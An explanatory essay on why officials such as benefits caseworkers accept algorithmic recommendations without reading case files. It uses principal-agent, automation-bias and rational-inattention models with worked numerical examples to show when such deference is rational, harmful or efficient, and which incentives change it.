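# Why officials accept algorithmic recommendations without examining the evidence, and which incentives keep them engaged

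## Officials, case files and algorithmic recommendations

Algorithmic decision support is software that proposes how a person should decide a case. It suits work in which officials face many similar decisions. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) lists audits, judicial sentencing and fraud detection among the fields where software scores cases for risk or priority. In many of these arrangements, a judge, caseworker or other civil servant keeps the legal power to decide, and the public relies on that person to catch the software's mistakes. This requires reading the evidence, which takes effort, and an official who accepts the proposal without reading it often loses little. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models of this situation that can explain why officials approve proposals without reading the evidence,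 without assuming that the officials are incompetent or in awe of the software.

### From file to decision

A case starts with a file, which in a benefits office might hold an application form, payslips, bank statements and notes of a telephone call. An algorithm processes whatever part of the file exists as data and recommends an action, such as paying or refusing the claim, sometimes with a confidence score. The official may then examine the case by reading and weighing the evidence in the file. Either way, the official accepts or overrides the recommendation, and the decision takes effect. A supervisor may later select the file for a sample check, or the claimant may appeal to a tribunal, but often nobody looks at the file again.

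The official therefore makes two choices, whether to examine the evidence and whether to accept the recommendation, and the office's records may show only the acceptance. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, call the first choice a "meta-decision", in which a person decides whether to work out the right answer or take the machine's. Economists call whoever sets the official's incentives the principal. For a caseworker, this is the ministry or agency that sets her salary and targets; for a judge, it is the court system or the legislature.

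A hypothetical caseworker has a queue of benefit claims, and each file reaches her with an algorithm's recommendation to pay or refuse. The recommendation is usually right. When it is wrong, that is typically because a document in the file contradicts the data the algorithm used. For example, the income register may still list a job when a letter from the employer shows that it ended last month. If she reads the file, she will probably notice the letter, though she may misjudge what it proves. Reading also takes time while the queue grows. If she wrongly refuses the claim, a household goes without money it is entitled to, and she may face a complaint or never hear of the mistake.

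### Effort in a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible result, so that a person who chooses consistently can be modelled as picking the option with the highest expected number. The standard way to include effort is to subtract the burden of making it. In Holmström (1979), a founding paper of contract theory, the person doing the work has utility U(w) − V(a), where w is pay, a is the action taken and V is the burden of taking it, which rises with a. The principal, for whom the work is done, benefits from it but bears none of V. This alone makes their objectives differ, even if both are honest.

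Holstein and colleagues use the same device to model a person who receives machine advice. A correct decision earns a reward and an incorrect one a penalty. Working the case out independently takes a fixed amount of effort, which the model subtracts whether or not the answer is right. Accepting the advice takes no effort. Since most recommendations are right, reading the file will usually just confirm the recommendation. Whether a caseworker reads it therefore depends on whether the errors she expects to catch are worth the effort to her.

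Holmström (2018), in a Nobel lecture, warns against taking "effort" literally. For an official, it includes time and concentration, but also the unpleasantness of a hard judgement and the other work left undone. A conscientious caseworker may dislike reading a file closely because the next claimant is waiting. Close reading then burdens other claimants as well as her, so it would be wrong to call her lazy.

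Psychologists have reached a similar view. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper, draws on behavioural experiments, brain studies and computer simulations to describe thinking as a choice among mental strategies, each with an expected benefit and a required amount of effort. Earlier work that the paper cites found that when a decision aid makes one strategy easier, people use it more. Many psychologists hold that people "satisfice", stopping once a result is good enough, whereas the official in the economic models maximises. Under either theory, a recommendation on the screen makes accepting it almost effortless, while the file may take just as long to read.

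### Why the principal cannot simply pay for reading

An employer who could observe work perfectly would reward employees for working and punish them for shirking, but in practice employers can often reward only the outcome, according to Social Science Space's account of Holmström's research. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, in which one party chooses an action that another party cares about but cannot see.

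Examination is hard to observe. A computer log can record that a caseworker opened a file and for how long, but not whether she weighed what was in it. The outcome of a single case is also weak evidence of examination, because an official who accepts a correct recommendation without reading the file still makes the right decision, and a careful reader sometimes misses an error. Some errors are never discovered because the wrongly refused claimant does not appeal.

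If the worker in Holmström's 1979 model were indifferent to risk, the principal could let the worker bear the full consequences of the outcome, good and bad, and the worker would choose effort as the principal would. Holmström instead assumes a worker who dislikes risk, which makes this arrangement too costly. It is even less practical in public service. No ministry makes a salaried caseworker pay for the harm that follows a wrongful refusal, and few people would take the job if it did.

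### Agreement, deference and bias

Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing a claim, a letter from the employer in the file supports the claim, and the caseworker signs the refusal. The office's records could look the same in each of three cases. She may have read the letter, doubted that it was genuine and concluded on the evidence that refusal was right, which is agreement after examination even if her conclusion was wrong. She may have left the file unread because reading it would have taken more effort than it was worth to her, which is rational deference. Or she may have shown automation bias, a psychological tendency to favour the algorithm's recommendation over contrary evidence.

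Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, while a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Psychologists call following a wrong cue an error of commission, and failing to act because the system gave no alert an error of omission.

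Definitions of automation bias are broad. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations, which could equally result from misplaced faith in computers or a shortage of time. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, goes further and treats a recruiter's failure to review applicants' data as automation bias in itself. Under that definition, every unread file is evidence of bias, whatever the recruiter's reason for not reading it.

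Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak when a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was within reach, and strong when the person has attended to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They exclude cases where the workload made checking unreasonably burdensome, because the evidence was then not truly accessible. They also exclude deference that comes from institutional incentives. Overtrust cannot explain the preference reported in a survey they cite, in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk.

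Weak automation bias remains hard to tell from rational deference. The psychological explanation for the bias is that people are "cognitive misers" who spare themselves mental work, but sparing effort can also be a rational calculation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency, a close relative of the bias, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as one would expect if people ration limited attention. The workable test is whether officials defer less when errors have worse consequences for them or when checking becomes easier. They should if they are calculating whether checking is worth the effort, whereas a fixed habit should persist.

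Strong bias is easier to distinguish from a wish to save effort, which can hardly motivate someone who has already made their own assessment. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists dropped their own assessment for a conflicting recommendation. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with an error in 38.

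A sceptic may reply that it could still have been sensible for unsure pathologists to side with a system that had served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well placed when it matches the system's actual reliability, however unsure the user feels. That is a reasonable standard, but a split of 38 to 29 does not show that the pathologists could have known better beforehand. The same article describes stronger evidence from a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged for themselves that a partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

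Whether an official shows automation bias or rational deference determines which remedy might work. An official who overrates the algorithm has a mistaken belief or a bad habit, which training can try to correct, although training against automation bias has a mixed record. A caseworker who defers rationally may leave files unread while knowing exactly how often the algorithm errs, and a course on its limitations would not make the files any less work to read. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the solution is to change the incentives, not to train people or improve the machine's explanations. This slightly understates what explanations can do. According to the 2022 paper on overreliance, an explanation can change how much effort it takes to verify a prediction. One that led the caseworker straight to the employer's letter would make checking more worthwhile even if her pay stayed the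 same. Incentives also have limits. A bonus for examining files might get a strongly biased official to read the letter, but she might still accept the algorithm's recommendation.

### Formal and real authority

The idea that a person can hold the power to decide yet exercise little control is much older than AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave the idea its standard economic form by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

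Their model has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who proposes projects. (Aghion and Tirole call the superior the "principal". In a benefits office the person in that position is the official, not the ministry.) At the start the projects look alike, and at least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each party can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, at a cost g(E), and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has learned the facts picks the best project for the superior, worth B. A superior who has learned nothing can only take or leave the subordinate's proposal. That proposal is the subordinate's own favourite, worth on average αB to the superior, where α lies between zero and one and measures how far their interests coincide. The superior's expected payoff is

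E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term represents the cases in which the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. Because αB is positive, an uninformed superior does better by approving the proposal than by rejecting it or choosing at random, and so always approves it. The superior keeps the right to overrule but does not use it, so in these cases the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority.

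Caseworkers face two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole link to a loss of control, overload and urgency, and a long queue with a deadline combines them. As the number of subordinates grows, attending to each one becomes harder and the superior learns less about any single proposal. A superior with little time makes only a cursory investigation, and may approve without checking at all if their interests are close enough to the subordinate's.

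In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere, because their proposals are more likely to survive. The best organisation in the model is therefore always somewhat overloaded. Software produces recommendations whether or not they are likely to be accepted, so a ministry cannot use this argument to justify overloading its caseworkers.

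Athey and colleagues adapt the model by making one of the informed parties an AI. The AI learns the value of the projects with some probability and without extra effort, whereas the human still has to work to learn it. A human who has the right to decide but has learned nothing accepts whatever the AI recommends. The algorithm thus takes the subordinate's place, and the official keeps formal authority while the algorithm gains real authority over every case the official has not examined. The human in the model can choose a neutral option if no recommendation arrives, but a caseworker has to pay or refuse a claim, and if she hasn't read the file, her only alternative to the recommendation is to guess.

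Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect a refusal. Algorithmic recommendations don't need this correction, but the count is still ambiguous, because a caseworker who seldom overrides them may be reading every file and finding little wrong, or reading almost none of the files.

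## When accepting without examining is the official's best choice

Whether an official is better off not reading a file depends on how much reading it would improve her decision, how much a better decision is worth to her, and how much effort reading takes.

### Accepting the recommendation or solving the case

Holstein and colleagues use a model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). A correct decision earns a reward γ, and an incorrect one brings a penalty β. Solving the case independently takes effort worth λ, which accepting the recommendation avoids. The recommendation is correct with probability P_AI, which the person knows from an accurate confidence score. If she solves the case herself, she is correct with probability P_H.

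The expected value of accepting is

P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β = (γ + β)·P_AI − β,

and the expected value of solving the case is

P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ = (γ + β)·P_H − β − λ.

She accepts if accepting is worth at least as much as solving. Cancelling β and dividing by γ + β gives

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

She has γ + β at stake in the case, because a mistake both forfeits the reward and incurs the penalty. The fraction λ/(γ + β) is how much accuracy she will give up to avoid the work.

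Suppose an official would be right 85% of the time on her own and receives recommendations that are right 80% of the time. She has 100 at stake, and solving a case takes effort worth 6. The threshold for accepting is an accuracy of 0.85 − 6/100 = 0.79, so she accepts the recommendations even though she is the better judge. Solving a case herself would raise her chance of being right by five percentage points, which is worth 5 to her, less than the effort of 6.

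Even a person who never makes mistakes will defer under this rule. In one setting that Bansal and colleagues examine, the human is always right, the reward and the penalty are both 1, and solving the problem takes effort worth 0.5. This person accepts any recommendation with at least 75% confidence, knowing that as many as one in four at that threshold will be wrong. If the penalty is 5, the threshold rises to about 92%.

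Holstein and colleagues stress that the official in the example defers despite knowing both accuracy rates exactly. They describe this as a misalignment of incentives that disappears only when solving a case takes no effort, which overstates the problem. The misalignment arises because a public decision usually matters more to other people than to the official who makes it. If the 100 at stake were all that anyone stood to lose, spending 6 to gain 5 would be a waste, and the official would be right to defer. But if the public had 500 at stake, the same five percentage points would be worth 25. Holstein and colleagues come close to this view when they discuss ethics, accepting that workers may legitimately save effort in low-stakes settings if the loss of accuracy is modest.

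The assumption that the official knows P_AI is also a strong one. Bansal and colleagues warn that their rule can be dangerous in practice, because a confident system with a good record may still fail in unexpected ways when circumstances change.

### Checking a recommendation

Few officials ignore the recommendation and assess the case from scratch. The caseworker reads the file with the recommendation in front of her, looking for a reason to depart from it. A simple checking model, combining elements of published models, fits her situation better.

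The recommendation is wrong with probability p. If it is wrong, examination reveals the error with probability q, and she then corrects it. Examination takes effort worth c, and a wrong decision costs her s. The model assumes that examination raises no false alarms, so she never overrides a correct recommendation. If she accepts without reading, her expected loss is p·s. If she reads, she still misses a share 1 − q of the errors and also bears the effort, so her expected loss is p·(1 − q)·s + c. Reading is therefore worthwhile for her only if

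p·q·s ≥ c.

The public loses S from a wrong decision, so the corresponding condition for the public is p·q·S ≥ c. This counts the official's effort at full value, because her time is a public resource and her exhaustion is a real burden.

In the caseworker's office, 5% of recommendations are wrong, and reading the file reveals 80% of the errors. A wrong decision does 100 units of harm to her and 500 to the public, and reading a file takes 6 units of effort. One unit can be thought of as the burden of an ordinary minute of work. Reading a file saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 units on average, which is less than the effort, so she accepts the recommendation without reading. It would save the public 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 units, well above 6. Over 1,000 files, reading everything would take 6,000 units of effort and catch 40 of the 50 errors, saving her 4,000 units and the public 20,000. Her choice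 is harmful deference, meaning deference that is rational for the official in cases where the public would gain from examination.

If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, reading a file would be worth 0.8 to her and 4 to the public. Both amounts are below 6, the effort of reading it, so the public too would want her to leave the file unread, which makes this efficient deference. Some claimants would still be wrongly refused when reading their files would have caught the error. In the model, these losses count for less than the total effort of finding them. Someone who objects to trading a household's income against office time will not accept that judgement.

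The checking model is a special case of the accept-or-solve condition. Without false alarms, examining the evidence raises the caseworker's accuracy from 95% to 99%. With 100 at stake, the threshold is 0.99 − 6/100 = 0.93. The algorithm's 95% accuracy exceeds this threshold, so the caseworker's best choice is to accept without examining.

### What would change her choice

The table shows how far each quantity would have to move, with the others held at their starting values, before reading became worthwhile.

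| Quantity | Starting value | Caseworker reads if it is | Public gains from reading if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong recommendation (p) | 0.05 | at least 0.075 | at least 0.015 |
| Chance that reading reveals the error (q) | 0.8 | no possible value | at least 0.24 |
| Effort of reading (c) | 6 | at most 4 | at most 20 |
| Loss from a wrong decision (s for her, S for the public) | 100 and 500 | at least 150 | at least 150 |

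If the algorithm displays accurate confidence scores, the caseworker can apply her rule to each file. She reads files with a score of 92.5% or lower and accepts the recommendations on the rest, whereas the public would want her to read every file with a score up to 98.5%. An official who defers rationally may therefore override recommendations quite often, and she will have fewer files worth reading if the algorithm is more accurate.

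Even if reading the evidence exposed every error, it would be worth only 0.05 × 100 = 5 to the official. Training her to spot errors better would therefore not get her to read it unless reading also became quicker or mistakes mattered more to her.

Her loss s is an average over all her wrong decisions, including those that nobody discovers. If she loses 1,000 when a wrongful refusal is discovered, but only one in ten is discovered, s is 100. The public's loss S does not enter her condition. If rents rose and a lost payment did twice as much harm, she would have no more reason to read than before, unless the change weighed on her conscience and so raised s.

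A long queue raises c because the six minutes spent reading a file come out of other claims or the caseworker's evening, whereas they displace little when the queue is short. If a backlog makes each minute twice as valuable, c for the same file rises from 6 to 12. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be serious in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads and time pressure keep the burden of effort high.

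A study of patent examiners provides evidence from real officials, though no algorithm was involved. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Promoted examiners are also more experienced and might need less time, but the additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests the lost scrutiny had been useful.

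A heavy enough caseload can make harmful deference look efficient. If the backlog pushed c above 20, the public would also lose from having the caseworker read the files, because other claimants would wait too long. That would justify her leaving files unread given the office's current staff, but not the ministry's decision to employ so few people, since another caseworker could read the same files at a lower c.

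### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Evidence can be informative and still have no value to the official. In decision theory, the value of a piece of evidence is how much having it improves the expected result of her best decision. If she would decide the same way whatever the evidence turned out to be, its value is zero.

Suppose that a payslip is missing from 30% of the files with a wrong recommendation and from 5% of those with a correct one. If the official finds that the payslip is missing, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 5% to 24%, but it is still probably right. If a mistaken override does as much damage as a mistaken acceptance, she should accept the recommendation whether or not the payslip is there. Checking for it helps only if its absence leads her to more decisive evidence, such as the employer's letter.

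Strong evidence is equally useless to an official who cannot or will not act on it. If an override requires the signature of a manager who is never available, the employer's letter cannot change the outcome. So q must be the probability that the official both finds the error and corrects it. If a caseworker knows she has a strong automation bias and expects to side with the algorithm whatever she reads, her q is close to zero, and it is rational for her not to open the file.

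This reasoning covers only the current decision. Reading the evidence may also give a claimant the hearing she is owed or prepare the office for an appeal, and it teaches the official how reliable the algorithm is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who learn the truth about an AI's answer only when they verify it, and otherwise receive a weaker, overly favourable signal. A caseworker who has stopped reading may likewise go on believing that p is 5%, long after it has risen.

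### False alarms and skimming

The assumption of no false alarms matters because the caseworker receives 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small tendency to override correct ones does a lot of damage. Suppose she wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations she examines, and each such mistake does as much harm as any other. The public's benefit from reading falls from 20 to 10.5, which still exceeds the effort of 6. At 3%, the benefit falls to 5.75, and the public is better off if she doesn't read the files. Anyone who wants officials to examine more files therefore needs to know how often they override correct recommendations as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

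The model also treats examination as all or nothing, although a caseworker can skim. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance that an error remains unfound falls exponentially with time spent checking. Some checking is worthwhile if the error rate exceeds the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost by missing an error and the time needed to repair it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, missing one loses 600 minutes and repairing one takes 10, the break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

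If six minutes of reading reveals 80% of errors, the caseworker's average search time under this formula is about 3.7 minutes. Leaving repairs aside, her best choice would be to skim each file for 1.1 minutes, which would catch a quarter of the errors. The public would want her to spend 7.1 minutes and catch 85%. Harmful deference would then be hasty reading, which is harder to detect than unopened files. But skimming would gain her only about 0.2 units per file, so even a few seconds spent opening the file and finding the right page could make not reading her best choice again.

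Her choice depends on what she believes the error rate to be, and she may be wrong. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers that checked figures in briefs written by an AI, under costs stated in their instructions. When Lijo gave the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it switched abruptly from no checking to full checking as that rate rose to near the break-even point. When Lijo understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Software that follows stated costs is weak evidence about caseworkers, but the result illustrates why an observer would find it hard to tell low stakes from overtrust, since both produce faster and worse work. Lijo makes the same point about an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task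 chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants with access to the AI were faster and 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged correctly that little depended on the answer.

### Working alone, delegating or verifying

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, combine the two choices in one model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and use the result unchecked, or delegate it and verify the result. Putting more effort into verifying uncovers more errors, with diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand, with their usual chance of getting it right. Workers differ in how reliably they verify and how efficiently they do the task themselves.

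For any given amount of verification, the worker's expected utility is linear in the probability of delegating. The worker therefore does best by either always delegating or never delegating, unless the two are equally good, and a small difference in ability can switch a worker from one approach to another. Workers who are inefficient at the task and poor at verifying delegate without checking. Efficient workers who verify poorly do the task by hand, and the rest delegate and verify.

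In the main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%, and the worker has 14 at stake. The worker does better by delegating without checking than by working manually when manual work takes more than 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units of effort, which is the accept-or-solve condition. The institution has 26 at stake and counts only 30% of the worker's effort as its own loss. Under unchecked delegation, it loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves at most 5 × 0.30 = 1.5, since manual work never takes more than 5 units of effort here. Unchecked delegation therefore always harms the institution in this example, even when it is best for the worker.

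Huang and colleagues define "worker quality" as the institution's utility when the worker chooses what is best for the worker. They prove that, compared with a workplace without AI, quality improves if the worker's verification reliability is above a threshold that depends on the worker's efficiency. Quality is unchanged if the worker continues to work by hand or is exactly at the threshold, and otherwise it falls. The theorem assumes that success matters more to the institution than to the worker, after scaling the worker's stake by the share of effort the institution counts, and that more reliable verifiers detect more errors at the effort they choose. It does not assume that the worker is biased or has mistaken beliefs.

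A little more skill at verifying can make results worse, because a worker who used to do the task by hand may start delegating it to the AI before they can verify well enough to make up for its errors. A benefits office that buys an algorithm and offers a short course on checking it could end up with worse decisions than its caseworkers made before.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data from a radiology experiment, using one clinician's 38 cases. They counted a case as correct only if the answers on all 14 conditions were right. By this strict standard, the clinician was right in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI's output, while the AI alone was right in 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. The pattern resembles the degradation in the theorem, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and under the model this clinician would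 do best to work by hand. They present this as an illustration of the method, not an estimate of AI's effects.

### Whether people choose this way

The models apply as long as officials examine more, on average, when errors matter more to them or when checking becomes easier. Caseworkers do not multiply p by q by s before opening a file, but a rule of thumb learned from experience can produce this pattern. The models also do not assume that officials are selfish, because s includes any distress a wrongful refusal causes them.

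*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested for this pattern in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted wrong ones more often when the mazes were larger and so harder to check. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's path was drawn on the maze than when it was described as a list of directions. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, the average rate of accepting wrong suggestions fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

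Drawing the path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but, contrary to prediction, did not clearly reduce it in the medium ones compared with a bare suggestion. Solving mazes for small payments is also very different from deciding benefit claims. Still, the results are evidence against the view that people accept machine advice regardless of the consequences, as is the patent examiners' response to shorter deadlines, though neither shows that officials weigh effort against stakes accurately.

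The models still apply when people follow the rule only roughly. Bansal and colleagues suggest replacing the firm rule with one in which people accept a recommendation above the threshold only with some probability. Biswas uses a formula in which people are more likely to choose better options but never certain to. Under a rule of this kind, the caseworker, who would lose 2 units by reading, might read 12% of files. If her loss from a wrong decision rose from 100 to 150, she would read half of them, and at 200 she would read 88%. The exact percentages depend on how sensitive she is to the difference in payoff between reading and not reading, but she would read more as the loss rose however sensitive she is.

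A more serious difficulty is that officials may copy one another's habits. In Biswas's simulations, accepting unchecked answers becomes more attractive when users see their peers doing it. With low-quality AI and hard tasks, adding this influence raised a severity-weighted measure of overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51. In an office like that, reading would have to be worth more than c to the caseworker, because she would also have to go against what her colleagues do. Showing users when their colleagues verified answers reversed the effect in the simulations, even though verification took just as much work.

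## How a recommendation changes the evidence an official gathers

The checking condition determines whether an official reads a file, but she also chooses which evidence to look for. The caseworker can stop after reading the payslips, look only for a letter from the employer, or telephone the claimant, and the recommendation on her screen may change which she does. Economists study such choices with models of rational inattention, in which a person decides what to find out and how much before acting.

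### The price of becoming surer

Rational inattention began with the economist Christopher Sims. A person starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each thing that might be true, and can gather evidence to sharpen it. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(μ) = −Σ μ(x)·ln μ(x),

where μ(x) is the probability of possibility x. Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and 0.69 for someone awaiting the toss of a fair coin. Gathering evidence takes effort equal to λ times the expected fall in entropy, and λ is higher for someone who is tired or hurried.

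The caseworker thinks there is a 5% chance that a recommendation is wrong, which gives an entropy of 0.199. Reading the file, which reveals 80% of errors, would lower this to 0.056 on average. Since reading takes 6 units of effort and removes 0.143 of entropy, her λ is 42. Suppose that a mistaken override costs her 100, as a mistaken acceptance does. She then gathers evidence only if the chance of an error is above

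1/(e^(s/λ) + 1) = 8.5%

and below 91.5%. Between these limits, she reads until she reaches one of them, however unsure she was at the start. At 5% she reads nothing, much as in the checking model, where the threshold was 7.5%.

The model optimistically assumes that the official can choose exactly the evidence that bears on her question. It also assumes that reducing uncertainty by the same amount always takes the same effort, whether the evidence is the top sheet in the file or a record in another agency's archive.

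### More accurate decisions with more false alarms

In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) use rational inattention to model a person who decides, with a machine's help, whether a condition is present. The machine assesses part of the evidence, so that part takes the person no effort. A negative result rules the condition out, while a positive one makes it more likely and leaves the person to assess the remaining evidence. The researchers prove that the machine never lowers overall accuracy, and they extend this result to a machine that makes mistakes.

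A machine's recommendation can still make one kind of error more common. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where two of the researchers teach, gives the example of a doctor with little time who is checking patients for a rare disease. With the machine, she misses fewer sick patients, but she raises more false alarms and works harder.

Suppose 10% of patients are ill, a correct diagnosis is worth 100, and the doctor's λ is 72. She investigates only if the chance of illness is between 20% and 80%. Without the machine, she therefore treats everyone as healthy, which takes no effort and is right 90% of the time. The machine clears 80% of patients with certainty, and half of the remaining 20% are ill. She now investigates these uncertain cases until she is 80% sure. Among 1,000 patients, she misses 20 who are ill instead of 100, but wrongly diagnoses 20 healthy people as ill instead of none.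 Her accuracy rises to 96%, and her effort from zero to an average of 2.8 units per patient.

Her workload grows because the machine's recommendation gives her reason to investigate patients whom, under time pressure, she would have diagnosed without investigating. A doctor with more time, whose λ is 22, would have investigated every patient anyway, with an average effort of 5.9 units, and the machine would cut this to 2.8. Managers are most tempted to buy such software when staff are overloaded, which is when it can add to their work. The extra work arises only if the condition is fairly unlikely to begin with. When the machine mostly confirms what the doctor expected, her effort falls.

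Whether the public gains depends on how it weighs the two errors. In the hurried doctor's case, misses fall by 80 and false alarms rise by 20, so the public loses if a false alarm does more than four times as much harm as a miss. Many people would consider a false alarm that harmful in a benefits office where it means accusing an honest claimant of fraud. An official who counts the two errors equally would then serve the public worse with the machine than without it, despite being right more often.

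### When advice can lower the quality of decisions

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, ask when advice can make decisions worse even by the official's own ranking of outcomes. Their model allows any finite number of possible states and any set of actions and payoffs. The official receives the advice without effort, revises her belief, gathers as much further evidence as she sees fit and then acts. In some other models, she decides how much effort to make before the advice arrives. Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the quality of the final decision and do not count the official's effort.

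Let G(μ) be the average quality of her decisions when she starts from belief μ and gathers the evidence that is best for her. She begins with belief μ₀. Message y arrives with probability α_y and moves her to belief μ_y, and these new beliefs average out to μ₀. The advice does no harm if

Σ α_y·G(μ_y) ≥ G(μ₀).

Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for all advice and all starting beliefs if and only if G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If a line runs below the graph somewhere, some advice with only two possible messages leads an official whose starting belief lies between those two points to make worse decisions.

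With two states, G is convex for any actions and payoffs whenever effort equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. The caseworker's choice shows why. If the chance of an error is between 8.5% and 91.5%, she reads until she is 91.5% sure. Outside that range, she is already surer and acts at once. Advice can therefore stop her reading only by making her at least as sure as reading would have made her.

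This guarantee holds only if the effort needed to solve a case falls as the official becomes less uncertain. The official in the earlier example accepts recommendations that are right 80% of the time, although she could be right 85% of the time by spending 6 units of effort on solving the case. Without a recommendation, she would solve the case rather than guess, so the recommendation lowers her accuracy. This can happen even with two states because solving the case takes 6 units however much she already knows. Under the entropy model, she would need only a little more evidence to get from 80% to 85%, and she would gather it. Reading a real file also takes some fixed effort, so the theorem is less reassuring for a benefits office than it first appears.

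### Advice that ends a useful search

With three states, advice can do harm even if effort shrinks with uncertainty. In an example by Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients who are low-risk, 3 for the 10% who are severe cases, and −3 for the 60% who have a condition that makes treatment harmful. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, and λ is 1.

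Treating everyone would be worth 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 = −1.2 per patient, so a doctor who knew nothing more would treat nobody. Without AI, she does better by investigating. Her decisions are then worth 0.364 per patient on average, or 0.120 after subtracting 0.244 for her effort.

An AI now identifies every severe case without error, and the doctor treats those patients at once. Each remaining case has a one-third chance of being low-risk and a two-thirds chance of being harmful, and she neither treats nor investigates. Her decisions are worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, a fall of 17.6%. She herself is better off, rising from 0.120 to 0.300, because she no longer makes any effort. The table gives the treatment rates that the model implies.

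| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Harmed by treatment | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Low-risk patients are worse off once the AI picks out the severe cases. The doctor used to investigate mainly because she might find a severe case, which is worth a lot, and she found many low-risk patients along the way. Now, telling the remaining patients apart with certainty would take 0.64 units of effort per patient and gain only 0.33, and a partial investigation isn't worth the effort either.

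Similarly, if software in a benefits office picked out every household facing eviction, a caseworker who used to read files to find those households might stop reading the other households' files. She would then no longer notice that some of them were entitled to a small supplement.

If the public had k times as much at stake as the doctor, the poorer decisions would outweigh her saved effort when k was above 3.8 (0.064k > 0.244). In the caseworker's office, k is 5, which is above that threshold.

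Chen and colleagues prove that wherever some advice is harmful, making advice progressively more informative can first lower the quality of decisions and then raise it. In the treatment example, quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300 as the AI goes from identifying no severe cases to identifying all of them. It then rises to 0.600 as the AI reveals the full truth about more and more patients. The AI would have to reveal the full truth about roughly a fifth of patients before decisions were as good as they had been without it.

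### Attention drawn to the wrong cases

Advice can also redirect a search without ending it. Chen and colleagues imagine an official sorting cases into three serious categories, each with a probability of 12.7%, and a routine one with a probability of 62%. A correct answer is worth 30 in a serious category and 5 in the routine one. Information takes a lot of effort to gather (λ = 100). A blind guess at a serious category is worth 3.8 on average (0.127 × 30), against 3.1 for the routine one (0.62 × 5), so the official puts all her effort into telling the serious categories apart and never answers "routine".

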